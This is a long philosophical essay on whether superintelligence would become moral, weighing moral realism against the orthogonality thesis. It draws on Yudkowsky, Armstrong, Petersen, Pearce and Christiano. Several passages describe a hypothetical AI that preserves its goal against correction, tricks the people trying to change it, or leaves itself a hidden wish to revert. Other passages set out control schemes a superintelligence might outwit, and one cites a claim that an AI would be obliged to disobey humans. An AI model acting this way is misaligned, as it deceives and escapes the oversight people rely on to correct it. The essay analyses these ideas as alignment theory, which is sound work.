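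A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay compared possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together as well as they can. Reasoning takes you from your starting point towards the nearest centre. The truth is presumably at one of the centres, but nothing distinguishes that one from the others, and from most starting points you would never reach it. The commenter still thinks there are moral truths and that we are probably on the right track, but only because of where we started.

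Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning lets us grasp new truths as well as make our beliefs consistent. Someone who at first saw nothing odd in Parfit's man, who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, could therefore come to see on reflection that the man is irrational. This does seem to happen to people, but they may already care equally about the other days of the week and be noticing that ignoring Tuesdays is inconsistent with that. It is harder to think of someone who came by reflection to value a thing that nothing in their earlier outlook favoured, as a paperclip maximizer would have to do.

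#### What people call wrong

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that GPT-4 could talk about morality as coherently as about anything else. Some of this ability may be knowledge about people. An anthropologist can learn which foods a village forbids, and predict who will be shocked by what, without believing that eating those foods is wrong. Similarly, a commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* said that believing in a privileged moral system in which an act is wrong is far from believing that the act is wrong.

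Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly distinguishes producing moral judgements, however satisfying people find them, from moral reasoning, which requires a system to work out for itself what principles it should live by. He says that current language models can't reason morally because they only predict the next token in a moral sentence. That reason is insufficient, since the same models solve hard mathematical problems by predicting tokens. Still, we can't tell from a model's good moral answers whether it has discovered anything. A model trained only on books written before 1700 would probably have produced the answer that slavery was acceptable.

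Lu uses board games to illustrate how a machine could do better. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with brute-force search and rules that people had written. AlphaGo later found Go moves that no one had taught it, and professional players began to study them. Lu thinks we might one day have reason to credit a machine with an ethics of its own if it found principles that people could learn from.

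AlphaGo could find out whether a strange new move was any good because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss. Physicists can run experiments, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. No such test tells us whether a strange new moral principle is true. We could ask people whether they like it, but then the machine would learn what people like rather than whether the principle is true.

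### Evolution and disagreement

A popular argument against moral realism is that evolution gave us strong feelings about cruelty, cheating and our own children because ancestors who had these feelings left more descendants. They would have done so whether or not the feelings matched any moral facts, so it would be a coincidence if our moral beliefs were true.

*Morality is Objective* answers that evolution made us clever, and we then worked out moral truths the way we worked out that there are infinitely many primes. It also argues that some of our moral beliefs seem useless for survival, such as the belief that people on the other side of the world matter as much as our neighbours, or the belief that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B, and B than C, then A must also be better than C). The essay adds that God could have arranged for our moral beliefs to be true, but admits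 that this won't persuade atheists.

The comparison with mathematics is weak because natural selection would have made us fairly good at finding truths about numbers, but not necessarily moral truths. Someone who saw three wolves go into a thicket and two come out was safer if he knew that one was still inside. A mother who protects her baby leaves descendants even if there is no fact that she ought to protect it. Transitive preferences are useful too, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led to trade in a circle, paying a little each time. Concern for distant strangers is a better example of a value without an obvious evolutionary use, though the essayist concedes that some people don't share it.

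A machine may be no better than we are at discovering moral truth, even though a realist might hope that not having evolved would help it. If it learns from our writing, it will absorb many of our evolved feelings, and if it doesn't, it may have nothing to start from. If evolution explains our moral beliefs without reference to moral facts, we also have no idea what a machine that found those facts would conclude. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggested that the correct morality might look almost arbitrary to us.

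So even if all four premises are true, we might not like the result. Sekatskaya writes that an AI which discovered that our values contradict the objective ones would be morally obliged to disobey us. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't expect a superintelligence to find that it ought to kill everyone, but he says that if killing us would be objectively good, then we should be killed.

Moral disagreement is a weaker objection to the first premise than people often think. Physicists disagree about the right theory of physics, and nobody infers that there isn't one. It is a more serious objection to the second premise, because philosophers are good at arguments and have mostly read the same books, yet they still disagree. In the PhilPapers survey, which let respondents choose more than one theory, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent deontology, which starts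 from duties, and 31 per cent consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. In the same survey, 48 per cent said it is permissible to eat meat, 26 per cent accepted only vegetarian food and 18 per cent only vegan food.

Bentham's Bulldog reasonably replies that philosophers also disagree about whether the mind is physical, and we would expect a superintelligence to settle that. Human disagreement shows only that human intelligence hasn't been enough. But that disagreement also gives us no trend toward moral truth to extrapolate from. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* granted that intelligence might lead to moral truth in the limit, but pointed out that a machine just clever enough to disempower humanity could be far from that limit.

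### Petersen's argument from learning goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show how a machine could become ethical without first discovering independent moral facts. He starts from the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is. It is unclear, for example, whether staples count, or whether a clip still counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

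A machine that learns its final goal needs a standard of correctness, and if that standard were another goal, the other goal would be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, or how well the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. Coherence alone isn't enough, because we can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. But the machine will also know that software can be copied and altered, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen thinks it will look backwards in the same way and see its designers' purposes as continuous with its own. A machine built to make paperclips will then try to make useful ones. Since the designers' goals aren't sharply separate from everybody else's, the machine will try to reconcile them all, and he thinks that this plausibly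 just is ethical reasoning.

The backward step is the weakest. A daughter may know why her parents wanted her to be a dentist, and use this knowledge only to tell them tactfully that she has chosen another career. Petersen also concedes that a machine might have a goal simple enough to program in advance, such as making objects of a certain alloy in a certain shape and size. If so, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and notes that the claims in his argument are much less plausible together than separately.

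### Multiplying the premises

The same is true of the realists' four premises. Suppose a reader, Nadia, thinks each premise is more likely true than false. The table gives made-up values for her probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Nadia's probability (invented) | Probability that this and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 80% | 80% |
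| A superintelligence would find them | 70% | 56% |
| Believing them would move it | 70% | 39% |
| The motive would be strong enough to win | 60% | 24% |

Nadia finds every premise plausible, but she should still think the whole argument probably fails. The 24 per cent is the chance that a superintelligence would become good by this route whatever its builders did. Her overall estimate of the chance of a good superintelligence can be higher, because the builders might succeed in giving it good goals.

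If a philosopher convinced Nadia that realism is certainly true, her figure would rise only from 24 to 29 per cent. She might even have to lower it again, because reasons to accept the first premise may also be reasons to doubt the third. Dung notes that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be motivational externalists, who think a moral belief motivates an agent only if the agent also has a suitable desire.

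Bentham's Bulldog says that his confidence in the orthogonality thesis is near 50 per cent. If he reaches that figure through this argument, with realism at 85 per cent, he must put the chance that the other three premises are all true at 59 per cent, or about 84 per cent each if he finds them equally likely. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* takes realism for granted and concludes that superintelligent agents are "very likely to be moral". If "very likely" means 90 per cent, the other three premises must average between 96 and 97 per cent each. The post acknowledges in a footnote that other motives could outweigh the moral one.

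## The case that a capable agent can have almost any goal

Pearce and the moral realists both expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to learn something that makes it stop making paperclips. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply by describing how such a machine would work and asking how learning a fact could make it stop.

### A model and a rule

In his 2013 exchange with Pearce, Yudkowsky described a machine with two main parts: a model of the world that predicts what each possible action will lead to, and a rule that picks the action with the highest expected number of paperclips (the average weighted by probability). The model starts by favouring simple explanations and revises them as evidence comes in. According to the entry *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine only has to prefer, of the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, even if a better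 action exists.

A paperclip-making machine doesn't need to enjoy paperclips, or believe that they matter or that its goal is less arbitrary than others. It can choose its actions by calculating how many paperclips each one leads to and searching for plans that lead to many, and neither step uses such feelings or beliefs. Yudkowsky told Pearce that ruling out this machine would also mean ruling out superintelligences that can do the calculation accurately and the search efficiently. Once a machine can do both, an engineer can connect the result to its motors so that it carries out the plans.

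He also asked Pearce to identify "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", however that mind works. Suppose the machine learns that agony is awful. It adds this to its model, which may change its predictions, for example about how hard people will fight to avoid agony. The rule then compares the predicted numbers of paperclips. The awfulness of agony can affect the choice in another way only if something else connects the model to the motors, and the engineers haven't built such a connection. Pearce has to show that this connection comes with understanding agony, whatever the engineers do.

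Pearce replied that he could easily imagine an unconscious machine like this. But if it ever stumbled on consciousness, he asked, how could the discovery leave its "utility function / world-model unchanged"? A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes. Pearce groups it with the world-model, while Yudkowsky's design keeps the two separate. The discovery would certainly change the machine's model of the world, but Pearce still needs to explain why it would also change the scoring rule.

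### Three plans for a factory

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory in a small town and must choose a plan for the year. It can carry on as usual, divert the hospital's electricity to the factory, or close the factory and give its electricity to the hospital.

The machine estimates that diverting the electricity has an 80 per cent chance of working, which would mean 50 million paperclips and 100,000 days of severe pain among the townspeople. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that an angry crowd will shut the factory almost at once, which would mean no paperclips and 10,000 days of pain. The expected number of paperclips is 0.8 × 50 million, or 40 million, and the expected number of days of pain is 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 10,000, or 82,000. The table gives these figures and those for the other plans, all of which are invented.

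| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected days of severe pain | Paperclips minus 1,000 for each day of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 10 million | 2,000 | 8 million |
| Divert the hospital's electricity | 40 million | 82,000 | −42 million |
| Close the factory | 0 | 500 | −0.5 million |

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory and can divert a hospital's electricity to it. If the machine wants as many paperclips as possible, it will divert the electricity. If it wants as little pain as possible, it will close the factory. If it wants paperclips but counts each day of severe pain as a loss of 1,000 of them, it will leave both running as usual.

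The three machines make different choices from the same predictions. Losing power would affect the hospital's patients in the same way whichever rule the machine follows, so we can change the rule without making any prediction less accurate. The paperclip maximizer has a practical reason to know about pain, since it needs to estimate how likely the crowd is to come.

Pearce would object that a machine can write "82,000" in a column without understanding pain. But to show that this machine is impossible, he would have to show that not understanding pain makes its predictions wrong, for example by causing it to misjudge the crowd.

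The example favors Yudkowsky's case by giving every machine both columns of predictions without any work. A real machine would have limited time and would have to decide what to investigate. A paperclip maximizer would study pain only as far as it affected paperclips, so after a few years it might know more about steel than about patients. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent has to choose which questions to study, but he doesn't think an odd goal would make it worse at science in general. A paperclip maximizer with no curiosity about electromagnetism would still study it if it saw that this would help it make paperclips. A critic who says the machine would fall behind without that curiosity has already noticed this benefit, and a machine at least as clever as the critic would notice it too.

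### Being paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky also argues from human abilities. If rich aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would remember to eat, and we would do whatever research helped. So the thinking that paperclip-making requires isn't especially hard, and a machine that wanted paperclips could do the same thinking without being paid.

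Someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to say that a superintelligence paid to make paperclips could be more intelligent than one that simply wanted them. That might be true if wanting paperclips required a mental defect, such as an inability to notice how pointless they are. But a superintelligence that wants paperclips can notice that humans find them pointless, and this doesn't change its estimate of how many it can make.

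One common argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is enormous. Yudkowsky admits that this would support about equally well the claim that a capable mind could hold any belief, including that 2 + 2 = 5. But a machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would miscount its steel and its paperclips, and its plans would fail, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't lead to errors of this kind.

A moral realist can reply that being wrong about morality is an error, just as being wrong about arithmetic is. That may be true, but the paperclip maximizer's choices don't depend on any belief about what is right, so correcting its moral beliefs wouldn't change what it does.

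### Why it would keep its goal

A superintelligence that could rewrite its own software could give itself a better goal, but it may not want to. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that some would if he took it.

The factory machine would reason in the same way. It expects to make 40 million paperclips if it keeps its present rule, and none if it adopts the rule that minimizes pain, because it would then close the factory. The number of paperclips is its only standard, so it rejects the new rule.

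The machine would still let people change its goal if that led to more paperclips. Suppose the townspeople have discovered its plan and will scrap the machine unless it lets them install the rule that counts pain as a loss. It will make no paperclips if it refuses, but 10 million if it accepts and carries on as usual, so it will accept unless it can find a way to trick them. One commenter in the 2013 thread suggested that it might leave itself a hidden wish to change back later.

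The argument shows that a capable agent would usually try to keep its goal, but not that the agent would succeed. Software has bugs, and the goal of a machine that rewrote itself thousands of times might drift a little each time. A commenter on the draft that Armstrong posted in 2012 suggested that this drift might carry a machine away from a bad goal and towards the right one, so that only someone who deliberately tried to build an unfriendly AI could end up with one. This is compatible with everything Yudkowsky says about Gandhi's pill, but the commenter didn't explain why the drift would go towards kindness.

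### The agents Armstrong has in mind

Armstrong defends the thesis first for agents that could exist in theory, then for AIs as capable as a person, and finally for superintelligences that people could build. He leaves moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by experiment. He says nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to go off because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

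Armstrong's restricted thesis leaves out goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. One example of the second kind is the wish to be less efficient, and another comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove, and becoming more intelligent would never help. But Armstrong doesn't exclude goals because they are impossible to achieve. An agent could want to disprove a basic law of logic, and it would soon work out that this meant proving logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

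Nor does Armstrong claim that we could take a particular agent and raise its intelligence while its goal stayed the same.

### AIXI

Armstrong's argument about agents that need only exist in theory relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and drops those that its observations contradict. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit of length. It then uses the weighted programs to predict how much reward each course of action would bring, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

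AIXI receives its reward as a number along with its observations, and the mathematics is the same whatever the reward is for, whether making paperclips or curing patients. Armstrong says that no other agent would do better by more than a limited amount.

No computer could run AIXI, which would have to deal with every possible program, including those that never finish. A computer could run some versions of it in principle, but they would need absurd amounts of computing power.

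A commenter on Armstrong's draft also pointed out that AIXI maximizes the reward it receives and has no goal about the world outside. If we rewarded it whenever a camera detected a paperclip, it could get the same reward by putting a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper refers to rewards where the draft had referred to goals in general. Yudkowsky agrees that it would be hard to redesign AIXI-tl, one of the computable versions, to care about something like the number of diamonds in the world. So AIXI shows that a very capable agent can pursue any kind of reward, which is a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis. But it is still a counterexample to the claim that every superintelligence would be kind, since an agent that cares only about its reward doesn't care about anyone's pain.

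To extend the argument from AIXI to machines that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI that wants paperclips and has to design a machine that would work in our universe. It would design the best paperclip maximizer that physics allows, and that machine could exist even though its designer could not. However, this argument assumes that a capable paperclip maximizer is physically possible. The same designer would fail to design a perpetual motion machine because physics doesn't allow one.

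### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

Armstrong therefore lists seven things we would have to believe if some goal G were incompatible with high intelligence.

1. No efficient algorithm in the real world can have goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
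4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue G.
7. Evolution could not produce a highly efficient intelligence with goal G in any environment.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". He grants that the last six follow from the first, so they don't make the denier's position seven times less likely. Listing them shows how much the first claim rules out.

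Armstrong thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. One commenter on the draft thought human nature supports the opposite conclusion, because a human society would accept very few goals in the long run. Suppose G is making paperclips. An enemy could perhaps frighten a country into making little else for a generation, but its people would be doing this to survive. This would show, as Armstrong argues, that a society can pursue paperclips efficiently, but paperclips would not be its final goal.

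### The range of human motives

Armstrong argues that if any human being has ever had a goal, we could build an AI of human-level ability with the same goal, if only by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals vary widely, since our species includes "foot-fetishists, religious saints, serial killers, instinctive accountants", and for centuries many people enjoyed watching executions.

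He then extends the range of possible goals. We could train a copy of a saint to become ever more saintly, or take a charity worker devoted to saving lives in countries she never visits and replace that goal with maximising the number of paperclips. He admits that such changes are speculative.

Armstrong also observes that people vary more in what they do as a means than in what they want for its own sake. With a gun to your head, you would walk dogs or fill in forms all day without becoming any less intelligent. So we could build an AI in two parts, one that wants only to survive and another that threatens to erase the first if it stops making paperclips. The second part would need little intelligence, since it only has to count paperclips. The intelligent part would still want only to survive, but the whole machine would behave as though it wanted paperclips.

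He also imagines an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans, as vengeful people sometimes do. If a machine could be devoted to ending all suffering, as Pearce hopes, another could presumably be devoted to stopping it.

These examples are less of a problem for Pearce than for the moral realists. He already thinks that ordinary humans understand one another's suffering badly, so he can accept that a machine with human abilities might have any human goal, however cruel. Some of the examples may also not be final goals. One commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that some serial killers hate their urges, and that many people with strong fetishes would be happy to lose them.

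### Convergence and incompleteness

The thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligences that people build, because any method of building them might be unable to produce some goals. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this could happen. The convergence thesis is the claim that all human-built superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range people have now. The incompleteness thesis is only the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-built superintelligence could have. Incompleteness would be enough to contradict orthogonality, but Armstrong says critics usually mean convergence, and he gives an essay by Jonatas Müller as an example.

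Stuart Armstrong thinks the convergence thesis sounds plausible only because of its wording. He says "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" seems reasonable, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. He also repeats a joke about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, because a chess computer has no information about hunger, and the critics are talking about machines with knowledge of everything.

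Armstrong's main argument is that an AI's builders would resist convergence. Suppose a dictator wants an AI that will keep him in power, and his engineers have heard that superintelligences become kind. They will test for kindness and try to remove it. If the AI improves itself, it will also try to keep its goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. The convergence thesis implies that the engineers and the AI will all fail, despite the warning and whatever goal the AI started with. Armstrong concludes that convergence is very unlikely. He says the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is easier to believe that some kinds of goals are out of reach.

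Armstrong adds that if builders keep missing the goals they aim for, we might expect machines to end up with a wider variety of goals than the builders intended. It would be odd for every miss to produce the same goal. A moral realist can reply that goals could converge on moral truth, just as explorers' maps of a coast became more alike as their instruments improved, because there was only one coast. But mapmakers want their maps to match the coast, and a paperclip maximizer doesn't want its goal to match anything. The realist also has to show that moral knowledge would motivate every superintelligence, and Bostrom denies that it would, even if there are moral facts.

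### Oracles and overseers

Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone could, they could connect it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions, then take the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips.

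An AI of human ability might not think of the best plans to ask the oracle about, but it could instead ask which plan would lead to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky regards this as a purely factual question, which someone could answer without any view about what ought to happen.

A critic could say that a superintelligence would refuse to answer, or would lie, because it understood how the answer would be used. But a machine that does this isn't an oracle, so the critic must claim that oracles are impossible. That claim is hard to accept, because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The critic would have to hold that a kind machine can make these predictions but would lose the ability if someone changed its goal.

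Armstrong's remaining arguments use tricks for controlling a superintelligence. A committee of AIs of human ability, all devoted to goal G, could check everything it does. Or its owners could promise a kind superintelligence a great reward tomorrow if it works on G today, switch it off tonight, and start a fresh copy in the morning with the same promise. To deny the thesis, he says, we must believe that no such trick would ever work.

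Many people who fear superintelligence believe it would outwit any overseers, so they can't use arguments that depend on overseers controlling it. Armstrong acknowledges that the committee argument fails if the AI is "fantastically superhuman". The oracle argument doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't require anyone to control an AI that resists.

### Whether goals and reasoning can be separated

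All these constructions have one component that reasons and another that supplies the goal. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that the two might not be separable at high levels of intelligence. To improve itself beyond a certain point, a machine might need "philosophical ability", the skill of solving confusing problems that nobody can state precisely. It might use this skill to find better ways of making decisions, and then end up using it to ask what its goals should be. Philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and the best possible philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain.

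Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should lead to one particular goal, and whether the suggestion would seem as plausible if it were about mathematical ability instead. He also said that philosophers seem to have made progress only on how to make better decisions given a goal, not on how to have better goals. Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help a machine achieve the goal it already had. The factory machine could agree that making paperclips is an arbitrary goal and still keep making them.

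The first commenter replied that humans don't have goals in this strict sense. We have habits and some vague values that we express in words, and these are too weak and indefinite to stop us from reconsidering them. Perhaps evolution nearly always produces creatures like this, who can acquire definite goals only by doing philosophy. This reply has some merit, since today's AI systems also learn their behaviour by training, and nobody writes a definite goal into them. Machines with goals as vague as ours might well change them after reflection. But a machine like Yudkowsky's, which started with a definite goal, would have no such reason to change it, and the thesis requires only one such machine for each goal.

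Someone else on the same page made an engineering argument. A superintelligence would probably consist of many computers some distance apart, which would have to cooperate despite communication delays. There may be only a few sets of rules that make this possible, and they may resemble morality. Even if they do, rules that stop the parts of a machine from fighting one another needn't protect anyone else, just as discipline within an army needn't protect outsiders.

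Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents we could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He settles on the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Even that claim is about which machines are possible, and it is little help in predicting which ones people will make.

### The cost of an unusual goal

AIXI has unlimited computing power, and real machines don't, so a critic can say that only some goals suit a machine of limited size. Yudkowsky answers that researchers have been designing agents that need less computing power and can rewrite themselves while keeping whatever goal they start with. By early 2017, the latest of these agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps for a statement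 of length n, then a statement of length 10 would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than any computer could perform. These designs are far from practical, but Yudkowsky says that a critic who relies on this has to claim that engineers will find shortcuts for an agent that protects sapient life and none for an agent that makes paperclips.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more doubtful in his comments on the article. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high. He suggested that the details of how a real machine behaves may have to reflect its goal at some level, in which case a machine with a complicated goal would need to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal.

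Yudkowsky clarified that he counted the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could think, say, 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that efficiency had to approach 100 per cent as systems became more sophisticated. Even if 50 per cent efficiency counted, he thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was too high, though he would then call it "very likely". Christiano didn't think a 5 per cent gap would matter very much in practice. He imagined two projects racing to build the most powerful AI, with productivity that varies at random by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still have about a 48 per cent chance of being the more productive.

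Christiano's doubts don't support the idea that a superintelligence would be kind. He thought that if some goals were incompatible with great power, human values were much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips. In one of the failures he imagined, systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence have the advantage.

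## Moral truth that does not move every mind: Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky agrees with Pearce that happiness is better than paperclips. In the 2013 LessWrong discussion with Pearce and others, he called himself a moral cognitivist and said that happiness is objectively important, but that a machine could know this and still make paperclips. People often find these claims hard to reconcile because they assume that a real moral truth would motivate any intelligent, well-informed mind. Yudkowsky had explained how he reconciles them in a series of 2008 posts, including a story about pebbles.

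### The pebble sorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members eat, mate and trade so that they can sort more pebbles. They agree about small heaps and have fought wars over large ones, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. The reader can work out that the correct sizes are the prime numbers, so heaps of 7, 13, 23 and 29 are correct and heaps of 8 and 9 are not.

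In Yudkowsky's parable of the pebble sorters, a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, whatever any pebble sorter thinks. A heap of 13 is correct because 13 pebbles can only form a rectangle with a single row, while a heap of 15 is incorrect because it can make three rows of five. A leader called Biko once proclaimed that a heap of 91 was correct, and his followers built many more, but they were wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103, showing that 1,957 is 19 × 103. Some pebble sorters, the "Heap Relativists", say that opinions about heaps merely drift with fashion. They are mistaken too, because whether a number is prime doesn't depend on opinion.

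Most pebble sorters expect a superintelligence to immediately recognize which heaps are correct. They believe that even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, it would have noticed the error and switched to a sensible number, such as 101 or 103. They are right that it would notice, since any competent machine would find that 91 is 7 × 13. But a machine built to make heaps of 91 has no reason to stop when it learns this. Humans also know that 15 isn't prime, and this probably doesn't lead them to take two pebbles off every heap of 15.

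Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximizer would regard human morality as we regard the pebble heaps. It could work out that a plan was cruel as reliably as we work out that 15 is 3 × 5, but it wouldn't care. "They know damn well that they're making you unhappy", he said of such machines in 2013.

An early commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the story. If the pebble sorters told a superintelligence to make "correct" heaps, it would realise that they meant prime ones, so anyone who builds an AI that can talk to people will give it roughly human morality without trying. The commenter was right that the machine would understand the word, but understanding it doesn't have to make the machine care about prime heaps. As someone replied, you also understand what the pebble sorters mean by "correct", and this hasn't persuaded you to spend your life making prime heaps.

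### Facts and a fixed standard

For a pebble sorter, whether a heap is correct depends on a fact, the number of pebbles in it, and on logic, which determines whether that number is prime. Yudkowsky thinks moral questions have the same two parts. Suppose three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it. Whether a division is fair depends on how large the slices are and on the rule that each person should get a third. A third each is still fair even if one of the three is a psychopath whom nobody can talk out of demanding the whole pie.

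In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the standard for "right" as a huge computation that takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. We use this standard all the time, although nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky explains moral progress by saying that people who accepted slavery were wrong by a standard they hadn't fully worked out.

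Yudkowsky thinks the standard for what is right doesn't vary with the person judging. He treats "right" like a room's being "at least 20 degrees", which you can check with only a thermometer, rather than "warm enough for Daniel", which depends on Daniel and may change if he catches a fever. On his view, if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, and he would have stopped doing what is right.

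The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing the theory as the claim that "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed." Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of two calculators on which someone presses 2 + 3. One is built to add, so if a fault makes it display 6, it has made a mistake. The other is built to answer the question "What will I display when someone presses these keys?", so any answer it displays is correct, even 6. Yudkowsky says that people who wonder what they should do are like the calculator that adds.

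He also shows why the difference matters with an example of an AI programmed to give its programmer whatever he wants, with stronger wants counting for more. It scores 20 points for making 20 units of something he weakly wants, and 60 points for making 30 units of something he strongly wants. If the thing he weakly wants is hard to make, the AI does best by altering his brain until he strongly wants something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then making lots of them. The programmer gets what he wants, but only because the AI changed his wants.

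According to *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote a good deal, "right" refers to what our present way of deciding would lead to if we knew more, considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. This sounds close to Ord's summary. The article avoids the trouble with the pill by starting from the mind the speaker actually has, rather than the one he would have after taking it. It compares rightness to the number of apples on a table, which stays at six even if a pill makes you count seven.

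### Why no argument moves every mind

A universally compelling argument would change the behaviour of every possible mind that understood it. Yudkowsky denies that there are any. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he imagines a machine in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the machine accepts some persuasive argument. Engineers could build an almost identical machine with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets it to −3 volts, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but depends on the mind that hears them.

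Yudkowsky thinks people resist the idea that a moral truth might not move every mind because they picture a ghost inside the machine, which reads the program and overrules it if it seems unreasonable. In his view, the machine contains nothing besides the program. An AI can review its own program, and perhaps even hand it back to the programmers for correction, but only because somebody built it to do so.

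The grey man could also make a machine reject the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. A 2013 LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, uses this to defend moral objectivity. Arithmetic isn't a matter of opinion just because some minds can't be persuaded of it, and the post argues that morality shouldn't be either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an objective truth must be able to convince everybody.

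Yudkowsky's point that a machine could be built to reject any argument is a weak answer to Pearce and the moral realists, who never expected to convince such a machine. One commenter said that people who call an argument universally compelling mean that it would convince any rational mind, not lunatics or pocket calculators, and that a mind that rejects arithmetic isn't very rational.

The pebble example is stronger than the grey man example because the reader who leaves a heap of 15 alone hasn't rejected a good argument. He accepts that 15 isn't prime and makes no mistake, but he still doesn't care. A paperclip maximizer that chooses by counting expected paperclips can be just as free of error.

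Yudkowsky argues that if a superintelligence chose paperclips, however thoroughly it deliberated, this would not be evidence that paperclips are as worthwhile as anything else. Such a machine considers only what leads to more paperclips, never which goals are worthwhile. Its choice would be evidence about paperclip production but not about value, just as our indifference to pebble heaps is not evidence about whether 15 is prime.

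### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once held the view he later attacked. He read Pearce at 16, and in 2013 he attributed the belief that happiness is really, intrinsically preferable to both Pearce and "Eliezer circa 1996". *No Universally Compelling Arguments* lists his 1996 self among people who hoped that an AI free of human interference would arrive at virtue.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky recalls thinking it was his duty to be ready to obey an external morality, which he calls "a great light in the sky", as soon as he discovered it. He therefore questioned everything, including whether human lives and happiness had any value. He says that in 2003, when he thought he had understood why it feels as though happiness must move every mind that understands it, he definitely rejected that idea.

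He also came to doubt that an external morality would be any use. If the light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness and told us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it, and he thinks we would have no moral reason to. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that we should be killed if that would be objectively good, so he has to take such an announcement more seriously.

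### Whether this is relativism

Some commenters in 2008 thought Yudkowsky was a relativist who refused to admit it. One pointed out that his reasoning works equally well if we replace human values with the pebble sorters' values. Yudkowsky had more or less said so already. He puts a "p" in front of moral words when he uses them in the pebble sorters' sense, so a heap of 19 is p-correct and a heap of 38 is not. He says that humans are better than pebble sorters because we care about sentient lives, and that they are p-better than us because they care about heaps, all of which both species could accept.

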